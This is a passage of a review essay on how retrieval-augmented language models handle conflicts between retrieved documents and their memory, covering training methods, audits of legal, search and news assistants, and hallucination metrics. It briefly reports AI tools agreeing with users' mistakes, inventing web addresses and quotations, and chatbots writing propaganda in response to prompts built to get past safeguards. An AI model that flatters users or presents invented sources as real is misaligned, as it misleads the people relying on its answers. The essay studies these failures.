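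Chen and colleagues also tested using the five-step procedure only when there was a conflict. They had Gemini rate how strongly each passage contradicted its remembered answer, and applied the procedure to the 30% with high scores. Accuracy on the altered passages was 68.5%, only one point above what they would expect from choosing 30% at random. The ratings apparently did little to identify which conflicts needed the procedure.

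The prompt also helped three Claude models, by 2.2 to 4.6 points, but perhaps for a different reason. Chen and colleagues inserted "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the models' reasoning before they answered. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while Claude's barely changed. Claude's answers therefore don't seem to depend much on the comparison it writes out. The inserted sentence is partly an instruction to trust the document, so some of Gemini's drop may just come from following it.

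### Rewarding a correct memory

Training can teach a model to choose between retrieved text and what it learned earlier, without a longer prompt. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents one such method, Knowledgeable-R1. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better ones more probable.

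For each training question, the model writes some answers with the passage and some without it. Lin and colleagues then pool the two groups and calculate each answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The reward R_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose four answers from memory are right and four based on a false passage are wrong. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the remembered answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Training then makes the remembered answer more probable when the prompt contains the false passage.

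If the passage is right and memory is wrong, the signs reverse. But most useful passages are more accurate than the model's memory, so ordinary reinforcement learning would soon teach the model to ignore its memory. Lin and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the negative advantages of remembered answers by a factor β between 0.01 and 1. On ConFiQA, a benchmark with true and false passages, β settled at 0.01 within eight training steps, so the model received almost no penalty for a wrong remembered answer.

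One would expect this to increase prior bias. Lin and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B's results into the four combinations of document and memory, and compared them with reinforcement learning that used only the answers written with the passage:

| Document | Memory | Multi-step questions: ordinary → new | Single-step questions: ordinary → new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 93.2% → 95.2% | 97.3% → 97.8% |
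| Right | Wrong | 72.2% → 69.1% | 72.0% → 73.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 46.5% → 79.6% | 62.5% → 66.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% → 22.6% | 8.6% → 11.9% |

With the method, the model kept far more of its right answers to multi-step questions when the document was false, but corrected slightly fewer of its wrong ones when the document was true. On single-step questions, it improved slightly on both measures. The method therefore helped most on questions whose answers depend on several facts, where a model may have more chances to detect an error.

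The abstract's claim of no loss when documents are accurate is true relative to the untrained model, but ordinary reinforcement learning scored 2 to 4 points higher on four of the six sets with true passages. Lin and colleagues report that giving more weight to answers written with the passage closes the gap while preserving most of the benefit.

Half of the training passages from ConFiQA were false, and the test passages were made in the same way, so the model may have learned partly to recognize the alterations. However, the method still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on false passages when only 1% of the training passages were false.

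### Learning from debates

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which trains a model on records of debates. The model proposes an answer, a larger model criticizes it, and a third model determines when the debate ends, after at most five rounds. Training then raises the probability of right answers from the debates and lowers that of wrong ones. Only the training involves debates, so the finished model answers at normal speed.

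The table shows average accuracy over three sets of ConFiQA questions with true passages and three with false ones. An answer counts as correct if it is true, even if the passage contradicts it.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, true | Qwen2.5-7B, false | Llama 3.1 8B, true | Llama 3.1 8B, false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, no passages | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Untrained, with passages | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
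| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% | 89.3% | 46.2% |

TRACE did best with true passages, and with false ones it did about as well as Knowledgeable-R1 or better. So on this test, a method could improve greatly with false passages without getting worse with true ones.

Some of the gain comes from completing answers rather than from choosing between sources. Huang and colleagues noticed that models trained on conflicts often stopped too early and wrote "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", which exact matching marks as wrong, so they added a penalty for stopping too soon. Removing the penalty lowered Qwen's average over the six sets from 65.5% to 61.4%, a larger drop than the 2.8 points from leaving out the debates. The scores for the other methods are identical to those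 that Lin and colleagues published, so the methods compared were probably trained in two separate set-ups.

TRACE did less well when useful passages came mixed with distracting ones, as they do in most searches. On HotpotQA, Llama scored 31.2% with TRACE, 34.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 37.1% with Knowledgeable-R1. Huang and colleagues excluded training questions that the model couldn't answer from either the passage or memory, so TRACE doesn't teach a model when to decline.

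A prompt that asks for a similar comparison didn't help these small models. Lin and colleagues tested Astute RAG, which has the model write down what it remembers and reconcile that with the documents. When given false passages, Qwen averaged 10.1% and Llama 14.4%, both lower than with an ordinary prompt.

### Giving the model a conflict score

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes TCR, a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Two small encoders score whether the question and passage are about the same thing and whether they are factually consistent, and a third score estimates whether the model can answer from memory. TCR converts the three scores into vectors and puts them before the prompt. This adds 0.3% more parameters, and the model runs at 94% of its normal speed.

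The results for false documents contradict each other. The abstract says that TCR reduced how often misleading text overrode memory by 29.3 points. The results table labels lower rates as better on this measure, but the rate for Llama-3-8B rises from 19.5 with an ordinary prompt to 61.9 with TCR. The label may be reversed, since Ye and colleagues elsewhere treat a drop in the same measure as a deterioration. The result would then be an improvement of 42 points, which still doesn't match the abstract. Until Ye and colleagues correct the discrepancy, the trial can't show whether TCR protects correct memories.

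With TCR, Llama-3-8B's score for using the document to fill gaps in its memory rose from 42.4 to 69.2. On Natural Questions, when the top Google result was the only document, the model scored 54.8% with TCR, compared with 51.2% for Astute RAG.

Ye and colleagues also found that models switched to the document's answer about 42% of the time when the memory score was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. They suggest trusting the model's memory when the score is above 0.7. This rule would protect well-known facts from false pages, but a model can be just as confident about a fact that was true for years and has recently changed.

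### Declining to answer

If neither source is reliable, the best answer is "I don't know". Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied whether a model can tell when its documents contain enough information. They call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's classifications matched the human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

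The definition of sufficiency deliberately allows the plausible answer to be false, because a system in use doesn't know the right answer. A check for sufficiency can catch documents that are incomplete or contradict each other, but it would pass a single page that clearly states a false answer, such as that knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would also withhold many correct answers. Leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time with insufficient context, partly from what they learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence to decide when it should decline to answer. With this method, the share of the models' answers that were correct rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

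This measure leaves out the right answers that a system withholds. Suppose a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right now declines 20 of the 100, including 5 it would have got right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 69% (55 of 80), but users get five fewer right answers. Joren and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained a Mistral model to use sufficiency. The model declined more often and gave fewer right answers.

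*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trained models with the right answer as the preferred response if either the model's memory or the retrieved passages held it, and "I don't know" if neither did. In the second case, it marked the right answer as a bad response so that the model would not learn to make lucky guesses.

Their training gives extra weight to examples with a high conflict score:

$$\kappa = m_{\text{mem}}(S)\,m_{\text{doc}}(U) + m_{\text{mem}}(U)\,m_{\text{doc}}(S)$$

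Two small classifiers supply these values. One reads only the question, and the other also reads the passages. Each divides a total of 1 among "supported" (S), "unsupported" (U) and "uncertain". If the first gives 0.8 to S and 0.1 to U, and the second gives 0.2 to S and 0.7 to U, then κ = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58. If the second instead gives 0.1 to S, 0.2 to U and 0.7 to "uncertain", κ falls to 0.17.

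Shin and colleagues define "supported" to mean that the retrieved passages contain the right answer, whether or not the model's memory does. So κ measures how far the two classifiers disagree about whether the search succeeded, which is narrower than a conflict between two answers. One of the classifiers works without the search results.

They compared ERA with DTA, an earlier method that also trains models to abstain:

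| Measure | Qwen3-8B: DTA → ERA | Llama 3.1 8B: DTA → ERA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers when only memory held the answer | 38.0% → 60.6% | 51.0% → 50.4% |
| Right answers when only the passages did | 31.9% → 45.4% | 32.2% → 36.7% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 47.6% → 40.8% | 59.6% → 75.9% |

Qwen used both sources better but declined fewer unanswerable questions. Llama declined more of them and used the passages a little better. Neither model lost much in exchange for its gains, but the passages in the first row were mostly unhelpful search results, and it is easier to keep a right answer when the passage is off-topic than when it states a plausible falsehood.

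Llama used both sources better with a simple rule than with ERA. The rule was to decline when the average token probability was low, and it scored 56.8% in the first row and 39.2% in the second. But with this rule Llama declined only 31.4% of the unanswerable questions, so which method is better depends on how harmful a false answer is.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

If a remedy raises accuracy by g points with false documents and lowers it by l points with true ones, it improves overall accuracy only when less than g/(g + l) of the documents are true. The five-step prompt gained 15.1 points and lost 17.7 on Epi-Scale, so it would help Gemini only if fewer than 46% of documents were unaltered, and few organizations would keep using such a collection.

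Knowledgeable-R1 does much better by this measure. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raises accuracy on ConFiQA compared with ordinary reinforcement learning when fewer than about 92% of documents are true. With Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold is about 79%. TRACE has no such limit on ConFiQA because it improved both scores, but its losses on HotpotQA show that this doesn't hold for every kind of search.

These thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful. A hospital might accept a few more cases where the model fails to correct an outdated memory if it also gives fewer false doses. The hospital would then use such a remedy even when its documents are better than the thresholds.

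Each method also builds in an assumption about document quality. Pham Van and Tran's proof that no fixed way of choosing between the two sources is best for every collection applies to trained models as well as prompts. A developer whose documents are nearly always right would want a different balance from one who searches the open web, and could get it by changing the mix of training passages or the weights on the two sources.

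Facts that have changed since training are probably the hardest case for all of these methods. In the fourth step of the five-step prompt, the model checks whether a document violates established facts, and a correct report of a recent change can appear to do so. Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE were trained on questions with fixed answers. Shin and colleagues tested ERA on news events from 2010 to 2025, using genuine articles and altered copies, and Qwen's score for answering correctly was roughly twice as high with ERA as with DTA. But a model has no memory of events after its training cutoff, so testing it on those events can't show whether it would give up a confident memory for a true update while rejecting a false one.

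## Audits of search, news and legal tools in use

Many products now search before they answer, whether or not the user asks them to. Auditors have found faults in between a few percent and about three-quarters of the items they checked, depending on the product and what they counted as a fault.

Audits can measure how often a product makes errors in use, which experiments with planted documents can't, but they are much worse at identifying the cause. A false answer may come from a false or outdated page, from a good page the model misread, or from the model's memory overriding a good page. To tell these apart, an auditor has to see the text the model received and know what it would have answered without that text. Most products show only a list of links, and auditors usually can't turn the search off.

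### Legal research tools

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research, began selling chatbots that search their databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools with 202 questions, registered in advance so that the researchers couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong. They tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, in May.

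The answers were graded by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support what it said. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

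GPT-4 without documents hallucinated more often than all three legal tools. But for the two Thomson Reuters tools, much of the difference arose because they answered fewer questions. When they answered, their answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination. GPT-4's prompt also included an instruction not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it less likely to decline questions. Only Lexis+ AI had both a low hallucination rate and a high rate of useful answers.

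Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. Seventy concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 22 contained a false premise, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers get false answers in everyday work. The rates are also more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. Law still seems difficult for newer systems, since the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with web search hallucinated in about a third of their claims about legal cases.

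The three tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare the documents with the answers and look for causes of the hallucinations. These are the shares of hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed, and some answers had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 34% | 20% |
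| The answer relied on a source that did not apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 34% | 23% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the text | 28% | 49% | 61% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 3% | 0% |

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI found a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool cited the right case, *Robers v. United States*, which concerns what counts as returned property after a loan fraud, but reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. A better search would have helped with the first error but not the second.

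The list has no entry for memory overriding a document. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may stick to a general rule that appeared often in its training data when the retrieved text gives a special exception. An auditor who sees the right document next to a wrong answer would presumably classify the error as bad reasoning, so the third row may include some prior bias, though there is no way to tell how much.

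The tools did best on questions with false premises. When a user asked for a case showing that merely negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI correctly answered that negligence isn't enough and cited cases. But GPT-4 also handled these questions well without any documents, so the result may not show that search helps when the user is mistaken. The scoring of these questions was also generous, because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

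In another exchange, when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the case existed and the link worked.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 short claims and had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. About one claim in nine (11.0%) failed:

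| Result | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cited page mentioned the claim | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A cited page contradicted it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the source describes only a loop around it |
| The cited pages disagreed | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, when one source says 2023 |

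Grok's verdicts matched those of human readers on 98 of 100 sampled claims, but the 11.0% failure rate is probably too high. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also failed the check when the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it. Half of the searches were about sport, which makes the sample unusual.

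These three results bear on conflict more directly than most audits do. When the model's memory overrides a page that the overview cites, the claim should contradict that page. Only 2.7% of claims in this sample did, and some of those must be misreadings or forecasts that had changed. The test can't detect the harm that bad pages do, because a falsehood copied accurately from a cited page counts as supported.

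In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, between 16 and 18 September 2026. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. Of the 12,175 statements the researchers could check against a cited page, an estimated 56.7% were supported, plus or minus about 12 points, which is far below the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues reported for health.

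Google may have changed the product between April and September, but the methods differ enough to explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, from trending searches. The questions in the later audit, by Agnoli and colleagues, averaged 44 words, and some came from conversations with several turns. Xu and colleagues also split each overview into about 13 small claims, while Agnoli and colleagues used about seven longer statements, which have more parts that a page can fail to support. The model Agnoli and colleagues used to check statements was also stricter than people, and it rated only 47.1% of statements as supported before they corrected for its strictness.

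Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained such a claim. Most of the accuracy points that the overviews lost (89%) were for missing information rather than false information.

An overview's accuracy and completeness were almost unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the others (40.4% of the available points against 39.2%). Gemini may have written the overviews mostly from what it learned in training, or written them first and looked for matching pages afterwards. Another possible explanation is that the pages were outdated or disagreed with the doctors. Agnoli and colleagues point out that they would need Gemini's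 answers without retrieval to decide between these explanations.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. This advice is old and widespread, so Gemini may well have learned it in training. If so, Gemini added something from memory that didn't contradict the documents. This failure differs from prior bias, and a better search might not prevent it.

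### Invented web addresses

A citation can also fail because the page doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems cited in reports on 100 research questions. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this definition, 4.8% of the addresses cited by eight models with web search were hallucinated, compared with 10.7% for two deep-research agents, which write long reports.

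The second figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its 11,309 addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its 4,121, a lower rate than most of the simpler search models. So the audit doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend parts of addresses from several pages it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not inspect either system.

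About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, as one would expect if a search had returned them from an outdated index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy, so those models probably wrote at least some addresses without copying them from a search result. The archive is incomplete, however, and a few of these pages may have been real.

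Dead links are among the easiest faults to fix. When Rao and colleagues had three newer models test their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same check but kept proposing links that the check had rejected.

### Questions about the news

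*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of news answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found that 45% had a significant issue, described in the accompanying toolkit as something that could materially mislead the user.

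Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Sourcing issues include claims that the cited page does not support and answers with no sources. Significant accuracy issues were the next most common and appeared in 20% of answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
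| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, between 18% and 22%, so Gemini did not make noticeably more factual errors than the others despite its very poor sourcing. Similarly, the quality of citations in AI Overviews did not predict their accuracy.

The study's design may have made sourcing look worse than it usually is. Each question first asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could push it towards an old or unsuitable page when the broadcaster had nothing better. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment as if it were news. The graders also worked for organizations that compete with these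 assistants for readers and have a stake in how the assistants use their work.

Other errors came from misreading sources. The American government had put tariffs on Canada and Mexico to press them to act against fentanyl smuggling. Gemini's answer listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods subject to the tariffs, although the purpose of the tariffs was clear from the White House page it cited. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant issues with those quotations, some of which appeared to be invented.

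The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the newer one, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The share with accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The assistants may have improved more than these figures show, because the first test used paid versions of three of them. Even the newer figures now describe old products, including a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing them in July 2026.

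### Whether live search spreads false claims

Another audit appears to show that search has made chatbots more likely to repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading online. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated these claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames live web search, saying chatbots that used to cite their training cutoff now repeat what they find on unreliable sites.

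NewsGuard sorts every response into one of three groups, so the share that debunked the claim follows by subtraction:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots gave more false answers in 2025 than in 2024, but also more correct ones. Of the questions they answered, they got 26% wrong in 2024 and 35% wrong in 2025. If they had answered every question in 2024 at the same error rate, 26% of all responses would have been false. So about half of the 17-point rise in the share of false responses could come from declining less often, and the other half from worse answers or harder claims.

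Harder claims could plausibly explain the rise, because each round uses only ten claims. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard words each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious request designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Ten claims therefore produce 30 responses per chatbot and 300 in all. The rate of false responses varies a great deal between neighbouring rounds. It was 28% in June 2025, 20% in July (NewsGuard, *AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) and 35% in August. The 15-point jump from July to August is almost as large as the rise NewsGuard reports for the whole year. In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28% (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

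Another objection is that the audit includes malicious prompts. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has not necessarily been misled by anything it read, and most people don't ask for propaganda. NewsGuard could fairly reply that propagandists do, that misinformed people ask leading questions, and that a fixed mix of prompts can't explain a rise from one year to the next. Even so, the overall rate is weak evidence of how chatbots answer neutral questions.

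The audit also can't separate the effect of search from that of other changes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that AI companies had both given chatbots access to the web and updated them to answer more prompts. NewsGuard's explanation fits Perplexity especially poorly. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them (46.67%) a year later. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, so gaining access to the web can't account for the change. The pages it found may have become less reliable, or the claims harder to debunk.

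Search sometimes turns up propaganda. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that Gemini and other chatbots had cited a pro-Russian outlet under EU sanctions, including as a source for a claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products.

But a more recent test was fairly encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. According to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly challenged the false claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots, but still challenged the claims more often than not.

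One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had shelled in June 2026. Every chatbot identified the false premise. The models had probably not learned about such a recent attack in training, so search may have supplied the correction even though the prompt contradicted it. The chatbots might also have rejected the premise because it was implausible.

The claims NewsGuard tests are usually just as recent. Its June 2025 audit (NewsGuard, 2025) used claims about events from that month, such as the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. The models presumably had not learned about these events in training, so when they repeated a falsehood, a false page had rarely overridden a correct answer they had learned. The audit therefore mostly measures how chatbots handle unreliable pages and loaded questions about events missing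 from their training, not context bias.

### Answers that look like memory overriding a document

A few individual answers from these audits do look like prior bias. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. At the end of that month, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Copilot answered that the current pope was Francis and that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing Dutch Wikipedia for both statements. It almost certainly got the date of death from a page rather than from training, so it probably retrieved up-to-date text and still gave the old answer. The page may not have named his successor, in which case the model had evidence that its answer was wrong but did not have the correct answer.

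ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis. ChatGPT cited an irrelevant Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Gemini cited nothing. Neither answer shows that the model had retrieved anything about the new pope, so the searches may have failed and the models may have answered from what they learned in training.

Gemini also gave Radio France an outdated answer in May 2025, that Donald Trump might be re-elected, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. The EBU does not count such cases separately from those in which the source itself was out of date.

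An example from the legal audit shows how hard it is to identify the cause of an error from the answer alone. Until 2022, American courts judged abortion laws by whether they placed an "undue burden" on women, a standard the Supreme Court abandoned in *Dobbs*. Two of the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested described the standard as still in force. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the change, so its model either misread them or repeated a rule that had appeared many times in its training data. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI relied on a case that described the old standard. That outdated case may have caused the error, or it may only have reinforced what the model had learned in training.

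Asking each tool's underlying model the same question without documents would have helped to show whether the errors came from retrieved text or from training. If the model had answered with the new standard, the old case would be the likely cause of Lexis+ AI's error. If it had answered with the old standard, its training would be a plausible cause of both errors. Magesh and colleagues could query GPT-4, which Westlaw's tool appears to use, but they could not turn off retrieval in the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products.

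## Studies of how answers are judged false

The audits of search products disagree partly because their graders applied different tests, and so do the experiments. The definition of a hallucination matters most when a document contradicts the model's memory, because the same answer can then pass one test and fail another. Changing the denominator of the error rate can reverse the ranking of two models. The automatic judges in most recent studies also make enough mistakes to badly distort low error rates.

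### Opposite verdicts on the same answer

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) tested whether models base their answers on the text in the prompt. For about 1,000 grade-school science questions, they had a language model write several paragraphs of made-up evidence for a wrong option. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, it wrote evidence that wood is magnetic. They instructed the tested models to use only the information in the context, and gave them a point for choosing the false option.

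GPT-4o scored 96.3% without any text and 47.5% with the false texts. Ming and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline, but the two scores aren't on the same scale, because the first counts true answers and the second counts false ones. The second score would range from 0% for a model that never followed the false texts to 100% for one that always did. *RECALL*, another benchmark with counterfactual text, counts being misled by that text as the failure, and by that standard 47.5% is GPT-4o's error rate.

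The scoring in FaithEval makes sense given its instruction, which people followed about 95% of the time on a sample of the questions. But someone using a search tool gives no such instruction and presumably wants to know why branches actually float. Fan and colleagues object that such tests depend heavily on how well a model follows instructions, and so may not measure its tendency to hallucinate.

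*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input, whether or not it is true. The paper's example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics, asked in late 2024 of a model with a training cutoff of September 2023. The table applies three tests to four possible answers. The first and third rows are the paper's cases, and the other two follow from its definition.

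| Document | Answer | True? | Supported by the document? | Hallucination in HalluLens? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Tokyo, 2021 | No | – | No |
| Says Paris, 2024 | Tokyo, 2021 | No | No | Yes |
| Says Mars, 2024 | Paris, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says Mars, 2024 | Mars, 2024 | No | Yes | No |

The first two rows contain the same false answer. Under this definition, it counts as a hallucination only when a search supplies a document that contradicts it. Retrieval could therefore raise a model's hallucination rate without making any of its answers less true, so this rate is the wrong measure of whether retrieval gives people fewer false answers.

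Bang and colleagues draw the distinction because the two problems need different remedies. Training a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge. They also point out that the truth can be disputed, whereas a model's training data is a fixed reference. Fan and colleagues accept the definition but find it hard to apply, because outsiders can't search the training data of most models. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data, but a model may have learned a different version of a fact elsewhere.

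Faithfulness tests can also penalize the most useful response to a conflict, which is to report what the document says and add that it seems wrong. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of models as hallucination detectors, includes a judge's prompt with instructions to fail any answer containing information beyond the context, so a correct warning from the model's memory counts as a fault. FaithEval has the opposite weakness. It gives credit to any response that mentions the expected answer, so a response that mentions both the document's answer and the true one could pass.

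### What to divide by

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions, 14% of the 70 it attempted, or 25% of the 40 it did not answer correctly.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall in many fields, made the third version well known. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs it, defines the rate as

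$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and noted that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. A model that gets half the questions right and has a rate of 88% answers 44% of all questions falsely, not 88%.

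OpenAI also reports a "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but apparently as a share of all questions. From the accuracy and error figures that OpenAI gives for models without web access, one can work out all three rates:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
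| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The small GPT-5 model's false answers make up a smaller share of all questions than the large model's, and a much smaller share of the questions the model did not get right, but a larger share of the questions it attempted. The share of attempts probably matters most to someone who reads and acts on every answer, since it is the chance that a given answer is false.

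The third version is particularly misleading for comparisons with and without retrieval. Suppose a search tool changes the model in the first example to 85 right, 8 wrong and 7 declined. The model gives fewer false answers and many more true ones, but its rate on the Artificial Analysis definition rises from 25% to 53%, because search mainly reduced the number of questions it declined. The definition works for its intended purpose of comparing how models behave at the limits of their knowledge, and the benchmark's main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining.

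For long answers, researchers and developers can also report either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain an error. If 2% of claims are false and each answer contains 30 independent claims, about 45% of answers contain an error. On prompts like those in real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, while its share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower.

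Fan and colleagues' extractor collects only claims that have a citation, so a false statement without one doesn't affect the rate. This matters less in their test than it would elsewhere, because every question asked for citations.

### How often judges are right

Most of the recent studies use a language model as the judge, since checking by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. They then compared the students' agreed verdicts with those of three automatic judges:

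| Comparison | Does the reference exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

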